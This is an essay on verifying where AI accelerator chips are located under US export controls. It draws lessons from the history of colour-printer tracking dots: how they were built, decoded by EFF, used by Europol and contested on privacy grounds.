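# Lessons from covert hardware tracing schemes for verifying AI chip location

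## AI chips, export controls and the problem of knowing where a chip is

Location verification means checking that a chip is where its export authorisation requires it to be. Since 2024, researchers and legislators in the United States have proposed it for AI accelerators, the chips on which companies train and run AI models, because smugglers have been taking large numbers of them to China. Manufacturers and governments have been building tracing functions into hardware since the 1980s, putting identifiers or movement detectors into colour printers, processors, integrated circuits and machine tools, sometimes without telling the buyers. Some of those schemes have lasted long enough for people to discover them, evade them, argue over them and occasionally measure what they achieved. Location checks on AI chips have no such record yet, so the older schemes are the nearest thing to evidence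 of how well they might work.

### The chips and the controls

An AI accelerator is a chip with thousands of small arithmetic units that work at the same time. Training a neural network is mostly multiplication of large grids of numbers, and because the separate multiplications do not depend on one another, an accelerator completes them far faster than an ordinary processor. Many accelerators grew out of graphics processing units (GPUs), and the American company Nvidia designs the ones that matter most here: the A100, the newer H100 and H200, and the B200 and B300 of its Blackwell generation. Data centres use these chips by the thousand. The chips are also small and expensive. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, cites one smuggler's order of servers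 containing 2,400 H100s for $120 million, or $50,000 a chip.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China on 7 October 2022. It tightened the limits a year later with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Since then the government has both added and eased restrictions. In April 2025 the Commerce Department began requiring licences for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had developed to comply with the earlier limits, but it relented in July. In the intervening months, smugglers took more than $1 billion of AI chips into China, according to a Financial Times investigation cited in *Diversion and resale* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI. That December the Trump administration announced that it would approve sales of the H200 to China (McGuire, *China's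 AI Chip Deficit*). Tang and Tran judge in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) that the decision helps Chinese firms train frontier models in the short term and does not appear to slow China's effort to build its own chips.

The latest change, by contrast, tightens controls. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026, requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. BIS chose those countries for their risk of diversion, the movement of an exported item to a place or user its authorisation does not allow. Companies with a US headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter reports the sale.

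The rule also covers remote rental of computing power, which no location check could catch. A Chinese company can rent computing power on chips that sit legitimately in a Malaysian data centre, exactly where their paperwork says they are. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will supply a significant volume of computing power to companies with headquarters in China. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), interprets the requirement as also covering later changes of use, even by an owner who took no part in the original export.

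### From designer to user

A chip changes hands several times before anyone switches it on. American companies design most of the accelerators sold abroad, factories outside the United States make them, and firms such as Super Micro, Dell and Lenovo build them into servers. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), some customers then buy directly from Nvidia or a server maker, while others buy through a few large distributors. These distributors rarely deal with end customers and instead sell to resellers, which are smaller firms scattered around the world. Each sale is an opportunity for diversion, as Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) explained to Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?*. Because the factories are abroad, American officers have fewer chances to notice or intervene.

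Grunewald told the news site Transformer, in *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, that a shell company or distributor in a third country usually imports the chips legally, re-exports them to China and then disappears. Until November 2026, the legal shipment to the third country often needed no licence. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) covers five prosecutions with 14 defendants. In one of the cases, in Los Angeles, the papers for Malaysia and Singapore appeared valid when the goods left the United States.

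Nvidia and the server makers are not liable for what a reseller does with the chips unless they have "knowledge" that the reseller means to divert them. Avellar and Grunewald explain that warning signs in a transaction create a duty to inquire, and that an exporter cannot escape liability by deliberately staying ignorant. Foreign resellers are also liable under US law, but tracing chips through them requires access to company records, and perhaps inspections, in countries that may not have agreed to either. As a result, BIS has no reliable way to know where chips end up after the first export, according to Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, another think tank, in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*

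### How many chips go astray

Journalists had already reported large-scale smuggling of AI chips when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion. In written testimony to the House science committee, the policy analyst Gregory Allen said he had found no public evidence of large-scale smuggling before October 2023, but industry sources told him that big operations were under way by early 2024. By mid-2024, journalists at The Information had interviewed people in eight separate smuggling networks, each with evidence of completed deals worth more than $100 million.

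Nobody has counted the total, but three groups have modelled it, and Epoch AI compares their results. The table gives 90 per cent ranges in brackets. An "H100-equivalent" is a unit of computing power, so a newer, faster chip counts as more than one.

| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–25 | 378,000 (191,000–1,012,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
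| Epoch AI | 2024–25 | 466,000 (211,000–1,086,000) | 663,000 (294,000–1,593,000) |

Grunewald and Fist round their median to 140,000 and describe the plausible range as 10,000 to several hundred thousand. People who cite the estimate often omit the range. For example, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that wants mandatory location checks, gives only the 140,000. CSET's figure of "over 450,000" chips for the two years is consistent with Epoch's count of chips, but it is easy to confuse with a figure from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. ChinaTalk's 452,000 measures computing power.

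The methods explain why the ranges are so wide. Grunewald and Fist ran repeated simulations of two smuggling routes, varying their guesses for each unknown. In one, shell companies buy small lots from resellers, and in the other, cloud firms act as fronts and buy in bulk. Epoch made two estimates. Its diversion estimate starts with known allegations about chips leaving legitimate channels, discounts them for error and scales them up for undetected cases. Its resale estimate multiplies the number of vendors on the Chinese grey market by the volume each one handles. The medians were about 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents. Their closeness is only somewhat reassuring, because CNAS's model inspired Epoch's resale estimate. ChinaTalk also projected its 2025 figures from CNAS's 2024 ones, so an error in CNAS's work could affect all three organizations' estimates.

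The diversion estimate depends most on the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI puts this share between 10 and 80 per cent, with a median of 25, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Each smuggled chip that investigators find represents 1.25 smuggled chips if the share is 80 per cent, and ten if it is 10 per cent. Data on chips cannot settle which figure is closer to the truth, because they exclude the smuggling that nobody detected.

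Detected cases can set only a minimum for the number of chips smuggled, as Feldgoise says of the ten or more schemes that prosecutors and journalists have exposed. Strictly, though, only proven cases set a minimum. Epoch AI says its tally of allegations, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, is neither a ceiling nor a floor, since some allegations may be false and some of the chips may never have reached China. Two cases make up almost nine-tenths of that tally. One is the prosecution of people connected with Super Micro over the alleged diversion of $2.5 billion of servers. The other is a gap of about 50,000 between the number of chips that the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported and the number that Nvidia found at its sites. Epoch still thinks the true total is almost certainly above 300,000. That seems right, since a lower total would require that very little smuggling went undetected.

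Even the low estimates of smuggling are large enough to matter. Grunewald and Fist estimate that smuggled chips supplied between 1 and 40 per cent of the AI training capacity China acquired in 2024, with a median of 10 per cent. Epoch's median estimate for all chips smuggled through 2025 is equivalent to roughly a third of China's total AI computing power.

### What BIS can do about it

BIS looks for diversion using trade and licensing data, intelligence reports, industry tips, companies' own disclosures and checks on foreign premises. It can impose civil penalties itself but refers criminal cases to the Department of Justice. The indictments show that these methods catch people, but often long after the chips have gone. Epoch AI observes that detecting diverted shipments is easier than intercepting them, because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments.

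BIS is small for the job, with a total budget of $191 million in mid-2025. CNAS estimates that the profits from just three reported smuggling cases, about $140 million, were more than double the roughly $55 million the agency had for enforcement. The White House asked Congress for $313 million for fiscal 2026 and $450 million for fiscal 2027. Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even $450 million would close the gap, given the agency's outdated technology and the labour needed for on-site inspections, so they favour methods that private companies can carry out alongside it.

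Money may not be the only constraint, because better information about where chips are does little good if the people who receive it do not act on it. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report, presents the November rule as a rushed attempt by the Commerce Department to look tough after reports that it had knowingly ignored smuggling. In its press release, BIS (2026) credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule, which is an odd thing for an agency to say about its own regulation.

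### Knowing, proving and preventing

A tracing scheme lets someone other than the owner link a device, or what it produces, to an identity, a place or a time. The scheme is covert if the owner does not know it exists, and disclosed if the maker or the government tells the owner about it. The chip trade already has a covert example. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) quotes a Reuters report that US authorities secretly put location trackers in some shipments of advanced chips that they thought likely to be diverted. The trackers were separate from the chips. The location checks now under discussion would be disclosed, because Congress legislates in public. A covert scheme has the advantage of surprise, but it can lose that in a day, and its makers then have to explain the secrecy as well as the tracing.

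A serial number on a sticker is enough to identify a device, but it is harder to prove that the device is the one to which the number was assigned. The Super Micro case shows the difference. Prosecutors allege that inspectors saw non-working dummy servers after the real ones had gone to China, and that the conspirators moved serial-number labels from one machine to another before a Commerce Department visit. If the allegations are true, the inspectors could read the labels but could not tell from them which machines they were seeing. One broker has pleaded guilty to four counts, a co-founder of Super Micro has pleaded not guilty, and neither Super Micro nor Nvidia is a defendant.

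A chip can identify itself more reliably than a sticker can if it holds a device key, a secret cryptographic key that never leaves the chip. It can use that key to sign a statement about its identity or the software it runs, which engineers call attestation, and anyone with the matching public information can check the signature. The signature shows which chip replied, but not where the chip was at the time. Proving location requires a further link to the physical world, such as an inspector in the room or, in delay-based location verification, the time a signed reply takes to reach a trusted server. Location evidence also depends on identity evidence, because knowing that some chip is in Malaysia is useless without knowing which chip it is.

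Detecting a violation is also different from preventing one. A location check can show BIS that a chip is missing or in the wrong country, but somebody then has to investigate. A kill switch would let someone other than the user disable the chip remotely. Public debate often confuses the two, although the Chip Security Act, the bill in Congress that would require location checks, disclaims any requirement for a kill switch. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes the passage. Feldgoise expects location checks to deter some people by making smuggling more expensive, but he told Tavenner that nobody can know how large the effect will be.

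### Four questions for a tracing scheme

Any tracing scheme raises four questions: how it became known, how people evaded it and how difficult or expensive that was, on what grounds people contested it, and what evidence shows that it worked. People trust a scheme that its makers announced differently from one that outsiders uncovered. Some evasion doesn't prove that a scheme failed if it was expensive or rare. Objections to secrecy, to the tracing itself and to function creep (the use of a scheme for purposes beyond the one that justified it) call for different answers. Whether a scheme worked is usually the hardest question to answer, for the same reason that smuggling is hard to count, which is that records show convictions but not the crimes that people decided against.

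The older schemes were built for other purposes. Tracking dots, the tiny yellow marks that many colour laser printers add to every page, link a document to a printer wherever that printer is. A hardware watermark, a mark built into a circuit's design, shows who designed it. Relocation detection, a sensor system that disables a machine tool after a move until its maker unlocks it, is much closer to the problem of locating chips, but a machine tool can weigh several tonnes and an accelerator fits in a suitcase. The opponents also differ. Someone who prints a document at the office has little in common with a smuggling network that can spend $100 million on a single order and set up companies to receive it. A flaw that defeated one scheme may be harmless in another, and a scheme may have succeeded only because its opponents made little effort, so each comparison has to be tested on the point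 at issue before it is used as evidence.

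## How printer tracking dots were built in secret and decoded, 1980s to 2005

Manufacturers of colour copiers began adding tracking dots to their machines' output in the mid-1980s, but very few owners knew until 2004. Each dot is less than a millimetre across, and the pattern covers the whole page. Much of what the public knows about the scheme's origins comes from 650 pages released by the US Bureau of Engraving and Printing (2008), which prints American banknotes. The bureau gave them to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, but withheld the names of meeting attendees. A retired Xerox researcher supplied some of the earlier history from memory.

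### Why colour copiers worried central banks

Colour copiers made it easy to forge banknotes. The National Research Council's *Counterfeit Deterrent Features for the Next-Generation Currency Design* (1993) reported that most counterfeit dollars still came from lithographic presses. Forging with a press took skill, specialised equipment and supplies that only a few companies sold, none of which a forger with a copier needed. The study's committee called copying "pernicious" because it gave the Secret Service, which investigates counterfeiting, no leads to the source.

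Copiers, scanners and computer printers accounted for only $6 million to $8 million of counterfeits in 1992, but the figure had been doubling every year. The committee calculated that at that rate it would reach $1.6 billion to $2 billion in 2000. It didn't expect this to happen because it assumed somebody would act first. It was most concerned about the "casual" counterfeiter, an office worker or student who would never have bought a press but might try a banknote on the copier.

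Copiers and printers did become counterfeiters' usual tool. In the 2005 press article *Privacy worries?*, a Secret Service spokesman put their share of counterfeit currency at 56 per cent, up from 1 per cent ten years earlier. The earlier figure looks low, since the $6 million to $8 million made on such machines was well over 1 per cent of the roughly $100 million in fake notes passed in the United States or seized there by the Secret Service in 1991, though the two counts may cover different things. The increase while tracking dots were in use doesn't show that the dots failed, because inkjet printers were spreading at the same time and nobody knows how many forgeries there would have been without the dots.

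### A "voluntary" arrangement

In January 1993 the central banks of the large G-10 industrial economies formed Special Study Group 2 (SSG-2) with Australia and a European conference of banknote printers, to find ways to stop people copying banknotes with colour copiers or with scanners connected to personal computers. The Bank of Japan suggested working with the Japanese copier manufacturers, who negotiated through the Japan Business Machine Makers Association (JBMA). Its members made all the world's colour copiers at the time, so an agreement with the association could cover the entire market.

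Armand (1995), the Banque de France official who chaired SSG-2's steering committee, described the group's work in a letter to Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the US Federal Reserve. Two of the systems under discussion would make a copier refuse to copy money. The Japanese company Omron had developed a mark that central banks could hide in a note's design, and two European companies were offering fibres that a copier could detect in the paper with microwaves. The tracing system let the copier make the forgery and helped police find the machine afterwards. It was the only system already running, and Armand wrote that the JBMA had developed it "voluntarily".

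*Tracking dots in printers*, a history compiled from the released papers and European Union documents, casts doubt on that word and suggests that the manufacturers volunteered to avoid being forced. Some evidence supports this. Armand's committee thought governments might eventually need to ban imports of copiers and scanners without adequate protection, and it was setting up a group of experts to study the legal issues. SSG-2 also asked each country to consider legislation requiring the new features, according to minutes that Ferguson circulated to American officials working on counterfeiting (*ACD Steering Committee Meeting*, 1995).

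But the tracing system was already operating by 1995, so a threat made that year can't explain why manufacturers built it. The talk of import bans may have had more to do with the JBMA's resistance to the microwave fibres at the time. The evidence of earlier pressure comes from Peter Crean, a former senior research fellow at Xerox, in Quartz's *Computer printers have been quietly embedding tracking codes in documents for decades* (2017). Crean said that the United States might have tried to block imports of Xerox's early colour machines from Japan if they had lacked the dots. Other countries also wanted assurance that they could find a counterfeiter's machine. No US law required the marks.

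### Two starting dates

Published accounts date the scheme to either the mid-1980s or about 1993. Both dates are reasonable, because individual companies were marking pages years before a shared system existed for reading the marks.

Histories usually credit Xerox and Canon with developing the dots in the mid-1980s. According to Crean, Fuji Xerox, the Japanese joint venture that made most of Xerox's machines, used them first, when Japan had a serious counterfeiting problem. Xerox went along with it, he said, "because the machines came with it." Canon was at least discussing the idea by 1990, since the National Research Council cited a Canon source from that year. The council's committee described a cheap chip that would print a machine's serial number inconspicuously on every page, and judged it "technically feasible". The committee either didn't know that manufacturers were already doing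 this or chose not to mention it.

The shared system seems to have started in 1993, according to *Tracking dots in printers*, but the firmest evidence is Armand's statement that it was operational by July 1995. Each manufacturer sent the JBMA a list of its codes every year, and the association compiled the lists for law enforcement agencies. A note forged on a copier built in 1988 might therefore have carried a mark that most police forces had no routine way to read.

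### From a forged note to a machine

Police read the marks with a program called BITMAP. An officer scanned the forged note on an ordinary office scanner, and the program matched its marks to a manufacturer. The officer then used a contact list supplied with the program to ask the manufacturer to identify the machine. Stone (1998) told SSG-2's members in *Agenda/Summary for Plenary Meeting* that manufacturers did this free of charge.

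Even then, police had identified only a printer and still had to find its owner. EFF described how Dutch railway police did this while investigating forged tickets in 2004. The companies that sold printers kept databases of their customers and could match a serial number to a buyer. The buyer isn't necessarily the person who printed the page, especially if the printer is in an office or a copy shop.

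The evidence that BITMAP identified only the manufacturer is indirect. The JBMA's draft rules for distributing the program, which the Bureau of Engraving and Printing (1997) forwarded to the Secret Service, say its purpose was to identify "the specific color copying machine" behind a forgery. *Tracking dots in printers*, however, concludes that the program identified only the manufacturer. That fits Stone's summary better, because police would have had little need for the companies' help if they could already read serial numbers. The bureau's letter also mentions an "Add-Dot" tracing system without explaining it, so BITMAP may not have covered every kind of mark.

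Under the draft rules, the JBMA kept a master floppy disk and recorded every copy in a register. It would supply copies only to central banks and national police headquarters, after checking each request with SSG-2's secretary or the country's embassy in Japan. Each country had to name a custodian, who promised that nobody else would ask about the details of the software. The association had paid for everything until then, but it now wanted to charge each country 500,000 yen for a new version and 200,000 for each later upgrade. Its budget assumed 22 paying countries in 1998 and 30 eventually. The manufacturers were to contribute 500,000 yen each, for a total of 5 million, which implies about ten companies were involved.

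About 23 countries had the software by 1998, according to *Tracking dots in printers*. The *Distribution list of the Tracing System* from that year includes Morocco's Royal Gendarmerie, the Bank of Latvia, South Korea's national police and the Banco de México. The Bank for International Settlements (1998), which serves central banks, sent members the minutes of SSG-2's June 1998 meeting in Stockholm, and they list no participants from those four countries. Knowledge of the scheme had therefore spread well beyond the group that negotiated it. Europol, the European police agency, later ran its own decoding service.

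Dividing the information this way made police dependent on every manufacturer's goodwill. Delegates in Stockholm were reminded to report any company that caused problems over requests for information. Stone nevertheless called the tracing system a success that had helped police forces around the world solve crimes or convict counterfeiters, but he named no cases and gave no numbers. The JBMA claimed that the software had proved effective against counterfeiting in its proposal to start charging for it. Both statements came from organisations with an interest in the scheme, so they are weak evidence of how often it worked.

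### The code on a DocuColor page

The first code that outsiders worked out was that of Xerox's DocuColor machines, which many print shops used. EFF's *DocuColor Tracking Dot Decoding Guide* describes a grid 15 dots wide and 8 high. The grid measures about an inch by half an inch and repeats over the whole page, so a fragment of paper can be enough to read it. A dot in any of the 120 positions stands for 1, and a blank stands for 0.

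The top row and the leftmost column are for checking errors. Each of the other 14 columns has seven positions and represents a seven-digit binary number. From top to bottom, the dots are worth 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, so a column with dots at 8 and 4 represents 12. About four of the 14 columns were typically unused. Most of the others contained the printer's serial number, two digits to a column, and the date and time of printing.

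EFF published a complete pattern before its researchers could read it. They had printed the test sheet on a DocuColor 12 at a FedEx Kinko's shop in San Francisco. They converted each column into a number using all eight dot positions, with the top one worth 128. The guide later treated the top dot as a check and left it out of the value. The table compares the two readings, in decimal, for the date, time and serial number columns.

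| Column | All eight dots | Lower seven dots | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 50 | Minute |
| 5 | 140 | 12 | Hour |
| 6 | 21 | 21 | Day |
| 7 | 134 | 6 | Month |
| 8 | 133 | 5 | Year |
| 11 | 185 | 57 | Serial number, digits 7 and 8 |
| 12 | 28 | 28 | Serial number, digits 5 and 6 |
| 13 | 133 | 05 | Serial number, digits 3 and 4 |
| 14 | 21 | 21 | Serial number, digits 1 and 2 |

The page came from machine number 21052857, which printed it at 12:50 on 21 June 2005 if its clock was right. The serial number runs from right to left, starting in column 14. Counting all eight dots gave 140 for the hour and 134 for the month, which helps explain why the researchers didn't recognise a date.

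The check dots work by parity, which means they keep the number of dots in a line odd (or, in other codes, even). On a DocuColor page, every column and every row except the top one has an odd number of dots. The hour in the example, 12, needs two dots, so the printer adds a third at the top of the column.

Suppose someone reading the page overlooks the dot worth 8 in that column. The hour becomes 4, which is plausible, but the column now has two dots instead of three, and the row of eights has four instead of five. Both totals are even, so the mistake must be where that column and row cross, and the reader can restore the dot. If someone misreads two dots in the same column, the column's total stays odd and only the two rows look wrong, so the reader knows there is a mistake but not which column it is in.

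The parity dots protect against smudges and misreadings, but they don't encrypt the data. Anyone who knew the layout could read a DocuColor page without a key and use the parity dots to confirm that they had copied the pattern correctly.

### How outsiders worked it out

Journalists were asking about copiers by the autumn of 2004. The *List of Documents Produced to EFF FOIA Request*, an index of the papers released in 2008, includes an email from 23 September 2004 about responding to media inquiries on anti-counterfeiting technology. A month later, PC World magazine reported on the Dutch railway police. On 22 November it published Jason Tuohey's *Government Uses Color Laser Printer Technology to Track Documents*, which quoted Crean describing how the dots helped police find counterfeiters.

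Tuohey's article came from an interview, not a leak. Xerox's press office had set up the interview as part of a publicity campaign about the science behind the company's products. Crean told Quartz that the company's PR representative sat across the desk and nodded at everything he said. He had spoken publicly about the codes before, without much reaction. This time the article also explained how to see them with a blue light and a magnifying glass, so readers could check the story themselves.

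EFF's researchers began by printing eight specially designed test sheets at local print shops. They first examined them with a $60 children's microscope, then found that a blue LED torch and a magnifying glass were enough, because yellow dots look black under blue light. On Xerox pages they could see a repeating rectangle of dots and copy it down. They guessed correctly that a dot meant 1 and a blank meant 0. But they also thought the values might be encrypted, and they had too few pages from machines whose serial numbers they knew.

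So EFF asked the public for help. Volunteers printed the test sheets on any colour laser machine they could use and posted them to EFF, if possible with the printer's configuration page. Several hundred sets arrived, from about 100 models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Electronic Frontier Foundation decodes printer tracking dots*. Two volunteers, Patrick Murphy and Joel Alwen, typed the patterns into text files to make them easier to compare. Andrew Huang, an engineer, modified a scanner to shine more blue light on the paper.

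The team also printed the same page repeatedly on one printer. Seth Schoen, EFF's staff technologist, noticed that the right-hand part of the grid stayed the same while other parts changed a little at a time. Since the page was the same each time, the changes had to come from something else, such as a clock. The fixed part could identify the machine, and the researchers could compare it with known serial numbers. Schoen estimated that solving the code took about a week after the printouts arrived and that the project cost less than $1,000.

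EFF announced the result on 17 October 2005, according to BetaNews' *EFF* (2005), less than 11 months after Tuohey's article. It also put a program online that would decode any DocuColor page. EFF's *Tiny Dots Show Where and When You Made Your Print* pointed out that Xerox had indicated only the Secret Service could read the code. The researchers had expected to find a serial number, but the date and time surprised them. People who knew the mark existed had not known everything it recorded, and that added to the privacy dispute that followed.

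The team had decoded only one manufacturer's dots. Canon's were harder to analyse because they were not arranged in a rectangle. Crean recalled that the company twisted its pattern into a spiral. Schoen told Quartz in 2017 that some manufacturers had since moved to a second generation of the technology. EFF had never decoded it, or even found a way to detect it.

### Why the dots went unnoticed for so long

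Once people knew where to look, the dots were easy to investigate because owners could print marked pages on demand. They could choose what to print, note the time and find the serial number on the printer, so they had both the coded message and most of the information in it. Encryption would have made the message harder to read, but the dots would still have been visible under blue light. Manufacturers also couldn't recall pages that had already been printed.

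Without that knowledge, people had little reason to look. Journalists from Tom's Hardware printed a page at a Kinko's to see the dots, and even with a blue light they saw nothing until they switched off the overhead lamps. The dots then looked like specks of toner, except that they formed a regular pattern. Colour printers were also still something of a novelty in 2004, so many people probably rarely handled a marked page.

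Xerox also did not need to lie to its customers. Crean said the company told its sales staff not to lead with the feature but to confirm it if a customer asked. EFF (2005) noted in a request for Secret Service records that a German product sheet for the DocuColor 5252 included a statement that each copy carried an invisible code identifying the machine. A determined buyer could have found out about the scheme, but it was covert in practice for most owners, who had no idea there was anything to ask about.

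Secrecy also had a drawback for the authorities, because hidden dots could help police catch casual counterfeiters but could not deter them. The National Research Council's committee thought that invisible serial numbers would be an "excellent deterrent" to such people once the public knew about them. Armand's reason for discretion about the marks that made copiers refuse banknotes was that counterfeiters might get round them if their function became known. He gave no such reason for the tracing system, and someone who learned about the dots might simply decide not to copy money on a colour copier.

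## How printer tracking dots were used, contested and evaded, 2000 to 2026

European police were already building a central service to read tracking dots when EFF decoded Xerox's version in 2005, and they continued despite the publicity. Much of what the public knows about how they used the dots comes from *Tracking dots in printers*.

### Europol's decoding service

In 2000 Europol reported progress on a "bitmap register" of counterfeit money made on traceable colour copiers. The register was named after BITMAP, the police's decoding program. By 2003 Europol had persuaded the Council of the European Union, where ministers from the member states meet, to fund a "BITMAP intelligence centre".

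The centre's database was to hold both technical data on decoded marks and investigative data, including personal data about companies and people connected with them. Member states were to supply all the BITMAP data they already had, as far as national law allowed. Pooling the data could show, for example, that forged notes found by police in Spain and Poland came from the same machine, even before anyone knew who owned it.

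The ministers may not have understood what they were paying for, because the Council's document would have led a careful reader to picture the wrong kind of machine. It described BITMAP as "based on an identification of offset processes" used for counterfeiting banknotes, among other things. Offset printing uses plates on a commercial press, whereas tracking dots come from colour laser printers and copiers.

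By 2009 Europol was decoding marks in-house for countries that asked, and training their police to do it. It held courses in Brussels, Lisbon and Romania, and planned for Germany's federal police to teach the advanced level. Its help extended beyond the EU. Ukraine and Turkey were among the most frequent users of the service, according to experts in the Czech police, and Europol's instructors helped train Russian police. Training is harder to control than the registered copies of the software had been, because it can't be taken back.

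### From banknotes to documents

By 2007 Europol was handling more BITMAP requests about documents than about forged euros, according to *Tracking dots in printers*. This is the documented case of function creep in printer tracing, since the central banks and manufacturers had set up the scheme to protect banknotes. The technology could be used for other documents because a colour laser printer marks a letter in the same way as a forged €50 note.

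However, the claim gives no numbers, so "more" could mean a handful of requests or thousands. It also doesn't specify what the documents were. Police often use the word for passports, visas and identity cards, which counterfeiters of money sometimes forge too. When police raided a print shop in Colombia in June 2007, they found materials for French visas along with fake euros and dollars, according to Europol's report on that year. If most of the 2007 requests were about forged papers, police had extended a tool against one kind of forgery to another. Using it to find the author of a leaflet would be a much more serious change, and the claim does not establish that this happened.

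Tracing forged documents may have been part of the original purpose, at least as Americans understood it. In an early paper drawing on PC World's 2004 article, EFF described the concern as counterfeit currency and "government documents". The central banks' own papers from the 1990s are about money. In 2004, Dutch railway police were using the codes to investigate forged tickets, which are neither currency nor government documents. It is hard to say when police exceeded the scheme's purpose, because nobody had told the public what it was. When a scheme is disclosed, people can at least compare its later uses with its stated aim.

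Europol's public annual reports neither confirm nor refute the 2007 claim, though figures that would do so may well exist. The report for 2007 records 136,784 searches of the agency's main information system, but its section on forgery does not mention BITMAP. The civil liberties group Statewatch had already complained in its *Europol annual report for 2002* that the public version of Europol's report was a "sanitised" edition of the one for governments, and that Europol had stopped breaking down its activities by type of offence after 1999.

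### The argument over anonymous printing

Critics complained that the dots threatened anonymous speech, that no legislature had approved them, and that buyers did not know about them.

The complaint that drew most attention was that the dots could expose dissidents. When EFF announced its decoding of the DocuColor pattern, its lawyer Lee Tien compared modern pamphleteers to the writers of *samizdat*, the banned literature that Soviet dissidents copied and passed around by hand. Tien argued that dissident movements would always need anonymous paper and that the dots would make it easier for governments to find them. Danny O'Brien, also of EFF, gave The Register (2008) the example of leaflets that the Chinese government disliked, and said that tracing them even to a suburb or a print shop could put people in danger. Both argued from what the technology made possible, and neither named a dissident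 whom a government had found this way.

A US campaign called Seeing Yellow made a similar argument. Benjamin Mako Hill and other members of the MIT Media Lab's Computing Culture research group set it up, Dr. Dobb's reported in *Seeing Yellow Protests "Big Brother" Laser Printers*. Its website called the dots a "direct attack" on the privacy of printer owners and users, and above all on the freedom to speak anonymously. Hill's example was the Federalist Papers, essays supporting the US constitution that Alexander Hamilton and two other politicians published under a pseudonym in 1787 and 1788. Hill doubted that they would have written the same things, or published at all, if readers could have traced the essays to them immediately.

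EFF also used freedom of information requests to find out who had agreed to what. In a passage quoted by the fact-checking site Snopes, EFF inferred from the first documents it received that officials "may have convinced" the whole industry to build tracking into its colour laser printers. The documents did not prove this, and EFF kept its wording tentative. They did support the second complaint, because they showed an arrangement between central banks, police and an industry association, with no sign of a public debate.

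*Printer watermark obfuscation* (2014), by William Wesselman and colleagues, reported that no US law required companies to track printer users, and none prevented them from ending the practice or letting customers opt out. The security writer Bruce Schneier reproduced the paper's abstract in *Analysis of Printer Watermarking Techniques*. Some manufacturers had acknowledged the tracking in their documentation, but none had explained exactly how it worked or how much information it conveyed. Of these complaints, the lack of notice would have been the easiest to fix, because a paragraph in every manual would have told buyers about the dots without making counterfeit money any harder to trace.

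Officials also had reasons to support the dots, although they discussed them mostly among themselves. Colour copying had made forgery easier, and forgery was still a problem. Cronin (2005), in the newspaper European Voice, described an unpublished Europol report which suggested that advances in printing technology had helped euro counterfeiters. The dots were also a fairly restrained form of surveillance. They transmit nothing, so investigators can use them only once they have the page, and the serial number is of little use without the records of the company that made or sold the printer. The Secret Service maintained that it used the information only in criminal counterfeiting investigations.

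This defence reasonably describes how the scheme worked in the 1990s, but the restraint came from habit and private agreement, which officials could change without telling anyone. Europol's pooled database and in-house decoding were two such changes. An assurance from the Secret Service also did not bind police in the other countries that had the software.

### The European Commission's answer

The closest thing to an official ruling on the dots was the European Commission's answer to a parliamentary question. Satu Hassi, a Green member of the European Parliament from Finland, asked the Commission how the dots fitted with Community law on data and consumer protection. The legal news service Out-Law quotes part of her question. Frattini (2008) replied on 23 January, in *Answer given by Mr Frattini on behalf of the Commission*, that the Commission knew of no specific national or European laws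 on tracking mechanisms in colour laser printers and copiers.

Frattini wrote that information from tracking printed pages "does not necessarily include" personal data. But to the extent that it allowed someone to identify individuals, processing it "may give rise to the violation of fundamental human rights", namely privacy and private life, and might also breach the right to data protection. He cited the European Convention on Human Rights, the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and the 1995 Data Protection Directive, which applied regardless of the technology involved. He did not address consumer protection, so Hassi got no view on whether manufacturers should have told their customers.

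EFF welcomed Frattini's statement as a sign that the Commission shared its concerns. The Register was more careful, noting that Frattini had stopped short of finding a violation because Hassi had not supplied information showing that anyone was using the dots to identify individuals.

Such information existed inside the EU's institutions. Five years earlier, the Council had agreed to fund a Europol database for personal data on people connected with decoded marks. Frattini was the commissioner for justice and security, the field in which Europol works. Perhaps nobody in the Commission connected a question about printers with a police project called BITMAP, and the Council's garbled description of it would not have helped. EFF did not know either. In its response, it asked whether the United States was sharing its knowledge of the codes with EU governments, a decade after police in about 23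 countries had received the decoding software. Because of this secrecy, even after the dots themselves were public knowledge, both the critics and the Commission were discussing whether European police might one day do something that they were already doing.

### The Reality Winner case

On 5 June 2017 the news site The Intercept published a classified report from the US National Security Agency (NSA). A few hours later the Department of Justice announced the arrest of Reality Winner, who worked for an NSA contractor. The published pages carried tracking dots, and many news reports said the dots had led investigators to Winner. ScienceBlogs was still repeating the claim a year later.

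The FBI's sworn affidavit supporting the arrest gives a different account, which does not mention tracking dots. The Intercept had contacted the NSA on 30 May and shared a copy of the report to check that it was genuine. The pages looked folded or creased, which suggested that someone had printed them and carried them out of a secure building. According to the agency's records, six people had printed the report. Investigators examined their work computers and found that only Winner had been in email contact with the news site. When FBI agents questioned Winner at home, Winner admitted removing the report and mailing it.

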